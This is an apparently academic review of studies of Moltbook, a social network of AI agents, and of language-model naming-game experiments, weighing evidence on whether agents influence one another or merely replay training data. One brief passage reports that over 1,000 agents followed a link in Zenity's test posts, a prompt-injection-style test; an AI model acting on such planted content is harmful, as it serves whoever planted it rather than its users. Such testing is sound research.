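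In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook up to the end of July with six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just started letting users create communities. They grouped communities that shared more users than chance would predict, then checked whether the communities in each group had similar content. The average similarity on Reddit was 0.609, compared with 0.344 after shuffling. On Moltbook it was 0.426, against 0.347 after shuffling, so a community's topic seems to have much less to do with who comments there than it does on Reddit.

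They ran no such check on replies. The pattern of one account commenting on two others that never respond was more common on Moltbook, while mutual exchanges were more common on Reddit. But Moltbook's 45,507 commenters wrote an average of about 390 comments each, compared with about 62 on Reddit. Commenting that much would by itself produce many one-way links. Comparing the replies with a rewired network would show how much of the difference remained after accounting for this.

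A second kind of null model would simulate the feed. Each simulated agent would wake on a timer, fetch the top posts and comment with a probability that depended only on a post's rank. Posts with more comments would rise, and more agents would then comment on them. If the simulation produced heavy tails, short paths and clustering like Moltbook's, those patterns would not be evidence that agents respond to a post's text or author. None of these studies ran such a simulation.

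The closest attempt, by De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied a different population, the thousands of agents that edited a public wiki in June 2026. The wiki's records include what each agent could see before it wrote. A model with one adjustable number, in which agents copy what is in front of them, reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of how many agents met on a page. An agent that copies another's text is still responding to it, which is enough for the second step on the ladder of claims. But the model explains the heavy tail without assuming anything richer, such as lasting relationships.

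### What shallow threads can mean

The simplest explanation for shallow threads is that agents don't respond to one another. Duplicate comments support this, because an agent or script that pastes the same text under hundreds of posts isn't answering any of them. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 51.2% of comments were exact copies of templates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. But many of the remaining 48.8% may depend on the post they answer.

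The platform may also discourage replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and that in 85.6% of threads every comment was a direct reply to the post. They link this to the heartbeat page, which took agents through the feed, suggested a comment or a new post, and then ended the visit. An agent that follows these steps may never request the replies to its own posts. A ranking that makes replies hard to find would have a similar effect.

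Holtz may also have collected his data too early to capture many answers. About half of the comments in his data date from 30 January, and he collected them the next morning. An agent that joined at the start of 30 January and visited every four hours would have had at most nine visits to find a reply and answer it.

Later data show somewhat deeper threads. The deepest thread Zerhoudi and colleagues found had 47 levels. De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with 25 to 99 comments, and 13.2% of these were flat. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 85.6% because that figure covers every thread with at least one comment, and the median thread in that data had only two commenters. Depth increases little with the size of a discussion. The median discussion reaches level 3, and depth grows as the number of comments to the power of 0.1, so ten times as many comments would add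 only about 26% to the depth.

Some patterns from the launch phase didn't last. De Marzo and colleagues report that comments per post closely followed a power law at first but later fitted a lognormal curve better, and that the distribution of depths changed from one peak to two. Reciprocity shows no sign of recovery, as Di Ciocco and colleagues still found mostly one-way commenting in data that run to the end of July. They also found that posts matched the names of their communities less and less over time, while on Reddit the match stayed fairly stable.

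Changing the heartbeat page could help show how much the platform and the agents each contribute to shallow threads. Suppose Moltbook told agents to open the replies to their own posts first. If threads promptly became deeper, the old checklist would explain much of why they had been shallow. If agents read the replies and still didn't answer, the platform would be a less likely explanation.

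## Do agents change one another's behaviour?

A reply network records who answered whom, but it doesn't show whether the answer affected what any agent did later. An agent can comment on hundreds of posts and still write what it would have written anyway. It can also pick up a technique from a post it never commented on.

One agent's post can influence another agent in three ways. The post can shape the second agent's reply while it is in that agent's input. It can shape what that agent posts later through a saved note or leftover session history. If it ends up in the training data for a new base model, it can slightly affect every agent running on that model, including agents that have never visited the forum.

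Immediate influence is easy to find. More than 1,000 agent endpoints followed the link in Zenity's test posts, and eudaemon_0 denied a merger six minutes after another agent announced it. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case. On 9 February, 96% of posts on the site were token-minting text. The researchers found 886 posts discussing token minting in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of them complained about it. Owners may have prompted some of the complaints, but nobody would have written them if other accounts hadn't been minting tokens.

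It is harder to say how often comments respond to the posts above them. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared each comment with its post by dividing the number of different words they share by the number of different words in the two combined. They report an average of 0.69% in one part of the paper and 3.2% in another, and conclude that comments are generic. But this measure is low even for attentive comments. If a post has 100 different words and a comment has 20, five of them shared, the result is 5/115, or 4.3%. They also ran a classifier trained on human debates, which labelled 34% of comments as supporting the message they answered and 65% as having no argumentative connection to it. Interpreting those figures requires knowing how often the classifier would label a comment as supporting a post from a different thread.

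Most studies of influence look at what agents post later, which depends largely on memory, but the studies disagree about whether agents have any. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that agents keep no memory across sessions, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory as a feature that distinguishes Moltbook from earlier populations. The second account is more accurate for agents on OpenClaw, though these agents may not save anything from the forum. An account that runs on a simple script may have no memory at all.

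### Similarity without influence

Two agents that often comment on each other's posts may write alike because one has influenced the other. They may also write alike because they run on the same base model or have just read the same new instructions from the platform. Or the similarity may have come first. For example, two agents with security jobs may keep finding each other because both look for posts about security.

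The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that researchers generally can't use observational data on social networks to separate influence from this tendency of like to choose like. The problem arises when an unobserved trait affects both whom people link to and what they do later. Knowing whose behaviour came first doesn't solve it. Suppose one agent has instructions in its persona file to report cryptocurrency news at once, and another has instructions to write a weekly summary. They comment on each other's posts because both follow cryptocurrency. The first agent's posts will predict the second agent's posts a few days later, even if the second never learns anything from them. On Moltbook, the persona file is such a trait, because outsiders can't see it.

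Feng and colleagues report that conflict was "contagious". On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile too, compared with 3.6% on other posts. Hostile posts may well provoke hostile comments, but a divisive topic could produce both. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) treats such data more cautiously, stating that reply links show "conversational association, not causal intent".

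The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in 1993, which he called the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour consists of its members' behaviour, so when the two move together, it is hard to tell which is driving the other. A simple version for a Moltbook community is

*y* = β*Ȳ* + γ*Z̄* + η*z*

Here *y* is how much an agent writes about security, *z* is how much its persona file mentions security, and *Ȳ* and *Z̄* are the community's averages of these. β measures the influence of other agents' posts. γ measures any effect of the other agents' personas apart from what they post, for instance through their public profiles. Averaging the equation over the community gives *Ȳ* = (γ + η)*Z̄* / (1 − β), and putting that back into the first equation gives

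*y* = [(γ + βη) / (1 − β)]*Z̄* + η*z*

Even with every persona file, a researcher could estimate only η and the expression in square brackets as a whole. If both are 1, the data fit a community where posts have no influence (β = 0, γ = 1) just as well as one where they have a great deal (β = 0.5, γ = 0). Following agents over time can help, since today's posts can't have caused yesterday's, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that Shalizi and Thomas described.

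*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a community growing more alike without its members changing. The study followed 42 topical communities on Moltbook. (It gives the period as both 100 days and 18 weeks, which don't match.) Posts became significantly more similar to one another in 12 of the communities and less similar in eight, while the communities' vocabularies grew further apart. Agents active in at least ten different weeks did not grow more alike in any of the converging communities, which suggests that the convergence did not come from agents learning the local style.

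The change seemed to come from which agents joined and which stayed. Newcomers' first posts were more similar to the community they joined (0.47 on average) than to another community chosen at random (0.34), on a scale where 1 means the same content and about 0 means unrelated content. Agents whose posts were typical of their community also stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40.

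Li, Han and colleagues conclude that agents choose communities that already suit them. Some of this must be posts matching a community's label, since the gap was widest in a community named after the digital currency USDC, where one would expect posts about USDC. Some of it may even be influence, because an agent that reads a community's feed before first posting there could adjust its post to what it has read, and the researchers would count this as compatibility on arrival. If agents mostly adjust on their first visit, they would change little after that.

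### A test with baselines

Li, Li and Zhou do more than measure similarity. They define "AI socialization" as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any change due to the agent's own drift or outside events. They therefore need to estimate how much the agent would have changed without that interaction.

Their data cover 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments on Moltbook, from its launch to 8 February. They use a language model to convert each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They compare embeddings by cosine similarity, as Li, Han and colleagues do. The average embedding of several posts by an agent roughly represents what it was writing about at the time.

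To measure drift, they took each agent with at least ten posts, split its posts into an earlier and a later half, and calculated

*D* = 1 − cos(*c*ₑ, *c*ₗ)

where *c*ₑ and *c*ₗ are the average embeddings of the two halves. Drift was generally modest, and smaller among agents that posted more. Agents didn't drift in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's overall average as towards it.

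Li, Li and Zhou take the greater stability of busy agents as a sign of inertia, though they allow that small samples may make occasional posters look more variable. This sampling effect is large, and would make busy agents appear more stable even if all agents were equally fixed in their habits. If an agent never changes and its posts have an average pairwise similarity of *r*, its measured drift with *n* posts in each half will still be about (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *nr*). With *r* = 0.3, that is 0.32 for an agent with ten posts in total and 0.04 for an agent with 100.

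The lack of movement towards the site's average is better evidence, at least against the idea that agents across the site are becoming more alike. Agents could still be moving towards their own communities or regular contacts, since those movements could go in many directions and cancel out.

### Votes and later posts

The next test asks whether agents write more of what other agents upvote. Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into successive windows of, for example, ten. Within a window they picked out the top 30% and the bottom 30% by score, which is three posts each. Let *C* be the average embedding of the current window, *N* that of the next window, and *T* and *B* those of the top and bottom posts. The distance *d* between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Then

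net progress = [*d*(*N*, *B*) − *d*(*C*, *B*)] − [*d*(*N*, *T*) − *d*(*C*, *T*)]

The first bracket measures how far the agent has moved away from its unpopular posts, and the second how far it has moved away from its popular ones. An agent will usually move away from both, because the current window contains them and the next doesn't. Subtracting the second from the first corrects for this. If an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and its distance from its popular ones from 0.20 to 0.30, net progress is 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04, a small shift towards the popular posts relative to the unpopular ones.

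The baseline was the same calculation with the scores shuffled among the posts in each window. Shuffling keeps the agent's posts in order but breaks any connection between a post and its score. Net progress centred on zero in the real data, and its distribution almost completely overlapped the shuffled one. A version that compared word sequences instead of embeddings gave the same result.

### Comments and later posts

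Li, Li and Zhou then looked at what happens after an agent comments on another agent's post. They took windows of, for example, 20 of the agent's own posts before the comment and 20 after it. If *S* is the average similarity between the posts in a window and the post the agent commented on, the change is

Δ = *S*(after) − *S*(before)

For about 30% of the comments, they also picked a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on, and made the same calculation for it. Suppose the average similarity between an agent's posts and a post it comments on rises from 0.30 before the comment to 0.40 afterwards. Suppose also that the agent's similarity to the posts it did not comment on rises from 0.25 to 0.34, perhaps because the whole site is discussing an outage. Subtracting that rise of 0.09 from the first rise of 0.10 leaves 0.01 to attribute to the comment.

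Even the 0.01 might not be influence. If the owner gave the agent a security job that morning, the job could explain both why it commented on a security post and why it wrote about security afterwards. Untouched posts on other subjects wouldn't show the same rise, so subtracting the 0.09 wouldn't correct for this. The estimate can also be too low, because the agent may have read some of the untouched posts. If those posts influenced it too, subtracting the 0.09 would remove some real influence.

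There was hardly any rise in the actual data. The changes centred on zero, and their distribution largely overlapped the one for untouched posts. Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence".

### The search for leaders

Lasting influence might also show up as a stable group of prominent accounts. Li, Li and Zhou built a network for each day, with a link from each commenter to the author of the post or comment it replied to. They ranked accounts by PageRank, which gives an account a high score if it receives many links, especially from accounts that score highly themselves. They then found the largest gap between consecutive scores and counted every account above it as a "supernode".

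The top accounts' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, and each day had fewer than ten supernodes, but neither fact is strong evidence about leadership. The network grew from 19 accounts on 28 January to 19,753 on 2 February, so even if all accounts had equal scores, the top ten's share would have fallen from 53% to 0.05%. The supernode rule always finds at least one leader because a ranking always has a largest gap. In an unequal ranking that gap is usually near the top, so the rule tends to select few accounts.

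The daily change in supernodes is more informative. No fixed group kept receiving the most attention, although eudaemon_0, the agent that denied the merger, drew more comments over the whole period than any other account. But attention is not proof of influence, because an agent may attract thousands of template comments without changing what the commenters do later.

The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received comments that referred to real accounts or posts. They interpret this as a lack of shared memory. However, 81% of posts in their main data had comments, so it seems likely that few agents saw the questions or that the questions didn't appeal to them. The 30 unanswered posts are not evidence of whether agents would have named the same accounts or posts.

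### Posting after a reward

Feng and colleagues studied 148,335 agents up to 28 February and report that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". They tested whether agents post more after their most upvoted post, and whether their posts then fit their public descriptions less well. They did not test whether agents move towards the kind of content that earned upvotes, so their finding need not contradict Li, Li and Zhou's result, though it sounds like the opposite.

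The effect of upvotes on the amount of posting was measured by the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted post. A share above 0.5 was taken as a sign that the upvotes had increased activity. The average was about 0.60 among the agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval) and about 0.35 among agents in the middle of the ranking.

They don't give the ratio expected if votes had no effect. If each of an agent's *n* posts is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected ratio is (*n* − 1) / 2*n*, which is 0.33 for an agent with three posts and 0.45 for one with ten. The ratio therefore rises with activity even if agents ignore votes. It never exceeds 0.5, so something else must explain the 0.60, but it may not be an incentive. Early posts had less competition, which would tend to make the most upvoted post an early one. Zerhoudi and colleagues found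 that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% around 5 February. Older posts have also had more time to collect votes.

The result on descriptions also lacks a baseline. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity between an agent's posts and its description fell from 0.345 before its most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and similarity fell for 71% of agents. Feng and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that agents' posts match their descriptions less closely over their first seven days, regardless of votes. Splitting an agent's history at almost any point would therefore tend to show a worse match in the later part.

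Token minting makes this even harder to interpret, because token posts make up 57% of the dataset and most of them appeared on one day. An agent that received its best score on 5 February and began minting tokens on 9 February would count as having drifted after a reward. Feng and colleagues could check this by excluding the token posts and splitting each agent's remaining history at a randomly chosen post. If fit fell just as much, the upvotes would not explain the drift.

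### Pairs that meet again

Some agents do keep talking to each other. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,434 posts with 50,338 comments from the data release that Li, Li and Zhou used. Language models labelled each thread for three kinds of remark addressed to the original poster: affection, claims to have had the same experience, and requests for a reply. This approach comes from research on parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments that audiences form to people in the media.

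The original poster returned to 30.9% of threads with any of these remarks, compared with 17.0% of threads without them. Requests for a reply also went with longer-lasting contact. Threads containing one had 2.2 to 2.8 times the odds of repeated mutual exchanges between the poster and a commenter, depending on how the models did the labelling. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The comparison adjusts for the number of comments, text length and community.

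Abolhasani and colleagues used negative controls to check whether the remarks also predicted unrelated outcomes, such as links to other websites or technical content, and found no association after adjustment. They also shuffled the labels among threads within each community 1,000 times, and the shuffled data hardly ever produced associations as strong as the real ones. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of vocabulary or the mix of communities in the sample.

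The result is less certain for individual pairs than for threads. Across 28,650 pairs, one method of labelling with a language model gave an odds ratio of 1.67, but this was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.061) once the researchers allowed for the same authors appearing in many pairs. The other language-model method gave 2.01, which remained significant after this adjustment. A simple keyword search gave 0.58, an effect in the opposite direction, but it flagged requests for a reply in about three-quarters of all threads and is probably too crude to be strong evidence.

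The controls don't rule out differences between agents as an explanation. Some owners may have told their agents to check for replies. Such an agent would return to its threads, meet the same commenters again and perhaps attract more questions because it is known to answer them. It might not post more links than other agents, in which case the check on links wouldn't detect it. The order of events is also uncertain. The models labelled up to 12 comments from a thread, apparently including comments written after the original poster had come back, so some of the requests may have resulted from the poster's return. Abolhasani and colleagues fairly describe their findings as associations.

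### Why the results differ

| Study | What might change | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and Zhou | Content of later posts | Shuffled scores; untouched posts from the same day | No visible change |
| Feng and colleagues | Number of later posts; fit with the agent's description | No baseline | More posts from high-karma agents; worse fit |
| Abolhasani and colleagues | Whether a pair keeps exchanging replies | Unrelated outcomes; shuffled labels | More repeated exchanges where someone asked for a reply |
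| Li, Han and colleagues | Similarity within communities | Other communities; the site as a whole | Some communities converge, but their long-standing members don't |

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Two agents could answer each other every day for a week while their own posts stayed the same. Abolhasani and colleagues would count this as persistence, and Li, Li and Zhou would count it as inertia. Feng and colleagues' data also differ from Li, Li and Zhou's, which end on 8 February, the day before the large burst of token minting, and exclude posts repeated more than 1,000 times.

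Of the four studies, only Li, Li and Zhou's tests whether an agent's later content changes after a particular vote or comment and compares the change with what would have happened anyway. This makes their result on whether rewards change what agents write better supported than Feng and colleagues'.

### What the null results rule out

Agents can't learn from scores they never see, and an agent that followed the heartbeat page might never have checked how its earlier posts scored. The voting fault also made the scores unreliable, and they carried little information, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. If all ten posts in a window have the same score, the scores can't distinguish a top three from a bottom three, and shuffling them changes nothing. Unless Li, Li and Zhou excluded such windows, each would give the same result with real and shuffled scores.

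Li, Han and colleagues did find that posts typical of their community scored higher, but only slightly. They estimate that raising a post's similarity to its community by 0.1 would raise its score plus one by about 3%. Even an agent that tracked every vote would have trouble noticing that. The null result on votes could therefore mean that agents ignore approval, or that they would respond to it but received hardly any usable signal.

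The test on comments doesn't depend on votes, but its windows are long, so it could miss a brief effect. Suppose a comment makes an agent's next two posts more similar to the post it answered, by 0.10 each, and then has no effect. Averaged over 20 posts, the increase is only 0.01. Li, Li and Zhou present their results as overlapping distributions, without an average effect or margin of error, so their results could easily hide a shift of that size. Reporting the average difference from the baseline and repeating the test with windows of one, three and five posts would show whether there was a brief effect.

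Long windows also limit the test to agents that post often. An account needs 40 posts to fill both windows, while the average author in the data had about 7.5. Ten accounts wrote more than 40% of all comments, and some of these were probably scripts, which nothing on the forum could influence. If they posted enough to qualify, they would contribute a large share of the cases and pull the result towards zero, even if ordinary agents were learning from one another.

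Finally, embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. If an agent learned from another agent's post to back up its memory files every night, its behaviour would have changed in a lasting way, but none of these measures would show it if the agent kept posting about its usual subjects.

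## Can emergent structure be told apart from imitation of training data?

Even if better measurements did show that agents on Moltbook change one another's behaviour, Willison's objection that agents play out stories from their training data would still apply. Agents could influence one another a great deal and still produce only what their base models had learned from human writing, such as scripture or a manifesto.

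Researchers have debated this question in most detail for a much simpler population, in which two dozen agents try to agree on a letter of the alphabet. They disagree partly about what "imitation" and "emergence" mean.

### Kinds of imitation and emergence

An agent may copy text that other agents wrote, as when it picks up a slogan from its feed. It may reproduce something from its training data, which requires no other agents. Or it may play a role that its prompt suggests, as when it reads "You're becoming someone" in its persona file and posts about its awakening. The cue can be slight. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested agents for classic psychological effects and found that some appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A one-sentence persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect.

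"Emergence" is just as ambiguous. Azhar used it for order that arises across a population from local interactions. Others use it for novelty, meaning a pattern that was not in the training data, or for behaviour of the whole that can't be reduced to that of the parts. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, City St George's announcement of the experiment with letters, quoted the lead author as saying that what agents do together "can't be reduced to what they do alone".

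A pattern can be emergent in one of these senses and not in the others. For example, agents on a help forum might start to answer the oldest open question first. One agent happens to do it, others adopt the habit because it stops their answers from colliding, and after a week nearly all of them do it, though no instruction mentions it. Queues are common in the training data, so the pattern isn't novel. But it is emergent in Azhar's sense if the agents would have answered in many different orders without seeing one another's replies. A poem unlike any before it, written by a lone agent, is novel but not emergent in Azhar's sense.

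### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, Science Advances, 2025) adapted a game that researchers had already used in computer models and with human volunteers. The standard version had 24 agents, all running on the same base model. A program repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each then saw what the other had chosen.

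The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2". It listed up to five of the agent's latest encounters, with both choices and the points. It did not mention a population or say that the partner kept changing, and no agent earned anything for group-wide agreement. The program also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every encounter, so agents couldn't agree by taking the first one.

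Groups reached agreement with all four base models, and so did groups of up to 200 agents. When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups settled on A, which is not very interesting because most agents chose A before they had met any others. The results were more surprising when agents had no favourite on the list.

### A few rounds by hand

Take a list of only two letters, Q and M, and agents running on Llama 3.1, one of Meta's models. Ashery and colleagues measured how often such an agent chooses M, given what it remembers:

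| The agent's only memory | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50.8% |
| It chose Q, its partner chose M | 95.1% |
| It chose M, its partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| Both chose Q | 0.3% |
| Both chose M | 99.0% |

An agent nearly always repeats a letter that has just matched, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches to its partner's letter.

In the first round of a four-agent game, Agent 1 might choose Q and Agent 2 might choose M, so both would lose 50 points. Agents 3 and 4 might both choose M and gain 100 each.

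In the second round, Agent 1 meets Agent 3, and Agent 2 meets Agent 4. Agent 1 now has a 95.1% chance of choosing M and Agent 3 has a 99.0% chance, so they match about 94% of the time. Agent 2 has just seen its partner choose Q and will almost certainly switch to Q, while Agent 4 stays with M, so they have a 1.5% chance of matching.

If the likely outcomes happen, Agents 1 and 3 choose M practically every time in the third round. Agent 2, after two mismatches, chooses M 84.8% of the time. Agent 4, which has had one match on M and then a mismatch, chooses it only 15.9% of the time. On average, about three of the four agents choose M, the same number as in the first round.

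If agents always kept a matching letter and always took their partner's letter after a mismatch, a mismatched pair would just swap letters. The numbers of Qs and Ms would never change, so a divided group would stay divided. Agreement therefore depends on how agents respond to longer histories, where they follow these rules less closely.

The longer histories also show a bias towards M. An agent that remembers choosing M against Q and then Q against M chooses M 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the two letters alike, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would choose Q just as often, but it does so only 45.1% of the time. Over the eight most likely histories, the average chance of choosing M in the third round is 56.3%. So agents meet M more often, which pushes them further towards it.

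### Bias and committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, because a group can favour a letter even when its members show no clear preference at the start. To test how firmly a group holds on to a convention, they filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then added "committed" agents that always chose the other, and looked for the smallest number of them that could convert the group.

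| Base model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | about 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

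The researchers report collective bias in all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Llama models' results.

### The objections

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. One is that the agents' memory builds in agreement, because when two agents match, the program cuts each agent's list of words to the one that matched, which makes later matches on that word more likely whatever the language model does. They cite a line of the simulation code to support this.

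This rule belongs to the theoretical naming game, which the paper uses for comparison. In that model, simple simulated agents collect words they have heard and delete all but the winning word after a success. But the paper doesn't describe any such deletion for the language-model agents. Their prompts list both matches and mismatches, and always include every letter as an option. Some of the histories that Ashery and colleagues tabulated contain a mismatch followed by a match, and deletion would have removed the mismatch. Unless the code does something the paper leaves out, the objection doesn't apply to the language-model agents.

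The other, more serious objection is data leakage, which means testing a model on material that was in its training data. That data presumably includes much of the large literature on coordination games. An agent might recognise the game and converge with the others because it has learned that players usually do. The experiment would then show what the model had learned about conventions in training, not that a group of agents had formed one.

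Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by giving its description to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. The models were worse at predicting convergence, though many managed it.

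The test somewhat favored the objection. Its instructions were to look for a social-science theory, and the question about convergence assumed the game would converge. The 14 models included Llama 3 70B and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama 2 70B or Llama 3.1 70B, which had two of the three clear collective biases. Barrie and Törnberg also concede that the models did not explicitly identify the game as the naming game. Still, the test makes it hard to argue that the game was unfamiliar to them.

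### The reply

The original team, Flint Ashery (the same person as Ashery), Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), replied about a month later in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They define emergence as population-wide coordination from purely local interactions, whereas Barrie and Törnberg's complaint is largely about novelty. A convention could meet the team's definition even if every model had been trained on a textbook about conventions, so some of the dispute is only about what "emergence" means.

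The team's answer on memory is disappointing. They defend the deletion rule as integral to a standard experimental design, when they could have pointed out that their agents remember mismatches.

They answer the leakage objection better. They asked models whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. That is unsurprising, since the prompt names two players, but it does weaken the objection, because a model that treats the game as a contest between two players has no reason to follow a plan for bringing a population to agreement. It also means that when GPT-4.1 told Barrie and Törnberg the game would converge globally, it was describing two players who find a common choice and keep it.

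But a model's answers before a game may differ from what it would infer during one. In a human version of the experiment, several participants reported guessing that their partner had changed. The team suggests further research on how models update their view of the game as they play.

The reply's next point is that "locking in" would prevent agreement in a population. GPT-4.1 had said that rational players would lock in to their first successful choice. But if one pair matches on Q, another matches on M, and all four agents stick to their letters, the group stays divided for good. The argument is correct, and the figures above show that the agents did not lock in, since an agent with one match on M and then one mismatch abandoned M 84% of the time. Training may still have taught them how to respond to a mismatch, because copying one's partner after a failure is also a familiar strategy.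 But as the letter swapping showed, even that strategy wouldn't unite a group if agents followed it strictly. None of the advice the models gave included agreement across the population.

The team also argues that a committed minority could not overturn a memorised outcome, because agents acting out a script would ignore it. This is convincing if the script specifies a letter, but less so if the model learned a general habit of following recent partners, since enough committed partners would then change any agent's choice. The experiment shows that agents respond to what happens in the game, but it can't show where they learned to do so.

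According to the reply, the tipping points match human experiments and theoretical models. The main human experiment found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models suggest 10% to 40%, but the thresholds in the table range from 0% to 67%. This poor match helps the team's case, because a model reproducing the published result should have tipped near the published figure.

Finally, the reply cites Llama 3.1, whose agents abandoned Q even when there were no committed agents. All their memories were of successful matches on Q, and the standard advice would have been to keep choosing it. This is the reply's best evidence that the agents were not simply applying what they could recite about coordination games. It doesn't show that training was irrelevant, since the tendency to choose M must come from somewhere in the model.

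### Later experiments

Barrie and Törnberg do not seem to have published a reply. The other side has since published *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which tested four base models on eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent tended to choose "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

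Larger groups settled on the same option more consistently. When agents running on GPT-4o had to choose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in nearly 100%.

These results are relevant to leakage because the standard naming game can amplify a preference but not create or reverse one. The researchers know of no similar model that can do either. If none exists, a language model could hardly have learned these effects from the literature on the game.

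The same paper also undermines the claim about irreducibility. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different histories, counting the empty one. The researchers asked a single copy of each base model what it would choose after each history and stored the probabilities. They then simulated whole populations from these probabilities alone, and the results closely matched those of real groups. In these simulations, each agent's memory keeps its five most recent encounters. The groups still nearly always agreed, which is further evidence that agreement doesn't depend on the deletion rule.

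For very large groups they replaced the simulation with an equation:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with history *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with history *i* will have history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The first term accounts for agents leaving history *k*, which they do at each new encounter, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it from every possible meeting. All the probabilities come from questioning one model by itself. The group's behavior can therefore be calculated from how a single agent responds given each possible history. The weaker claim, that the group's choice cannot be predicted from an agent's first choice, still holds.

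*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports an outside test of 12 fairly small open models. Six formed a convention within 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Where full records existed, agents had matched in all of the first 20 encounters, always on the first name in the list. They seemed to be retrieving a known outcome without negotiating.

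But Bin Tareaf had shown every agent the names in the same order, which Ashery and colleagues had avoided. When each agent got a separately shuffled list, five of the six models needed 75 to 129 encounters to agree, and the sixth agreed in only two of three runs. Much of what had looked like retrieval was a shared habit of picking the first name on the list. The models still seemed to share preferences for certain names, which would explain why most of them agreed several times faster than agents in the theoretical naming game do.

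Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents for choosing different names, reports that convention formation was "not reversed", and counts this as a sign that the finding is robust. The result is hard to interpret, but if agents kept agreeing even when they lost points for it, that is a reason to suspect they were following a script.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict how they played. This suggests that asking models is a poor way to detect leakage. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) requires that models in a valid simulation not know the experimental context, and tests this by asking them to infer a study's goal from its instructions. Such a test can show that leakage is possible, but a model that recognises a study may not know what happened in it. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), several leading models correctly named the paper behind an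 experiment on price bubbles, but none knew how high the bubble went. They generally guessed between 100 and 300, while the true figure was near 1,000.

### When two explanations predict the same data

Barrie and Törnberg's title makes a precise claim. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data, in which case the data can't decide between them. A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

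ratio = P(data if interaction produced the pattern) / P(data if agents reproduced a known result)

The odds on the two explanations after seeing the data are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If someone initially thinks reproduction is three times as likely as interaction, a ratio of 1 should leave their view unchanged, while a ratio of 30 should lead them to think interaction is ten times as likely as reproduction.

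Agreement on a letter alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because agents should end up agreeing whether they learn from their encounters or already know the outcome from their training data, so Barrie and Törnberg are right about this finding.

Collective bias is different, because knowing that coordination games converge doesn't tell an agent which letter will win. If agents had only that knowledge, and nothing favoured either letter, each group would have an even chance of settling on M. The probability that all 40 groups running on Llama 3 would settle on M is then 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A small initial preference for M can't explain the result either, because single agents chose M slightly less than half the time. But if agents respond to their encounters in the lopsided way seen in the hand-played rounds, 40 out of 40 is unremarkable.

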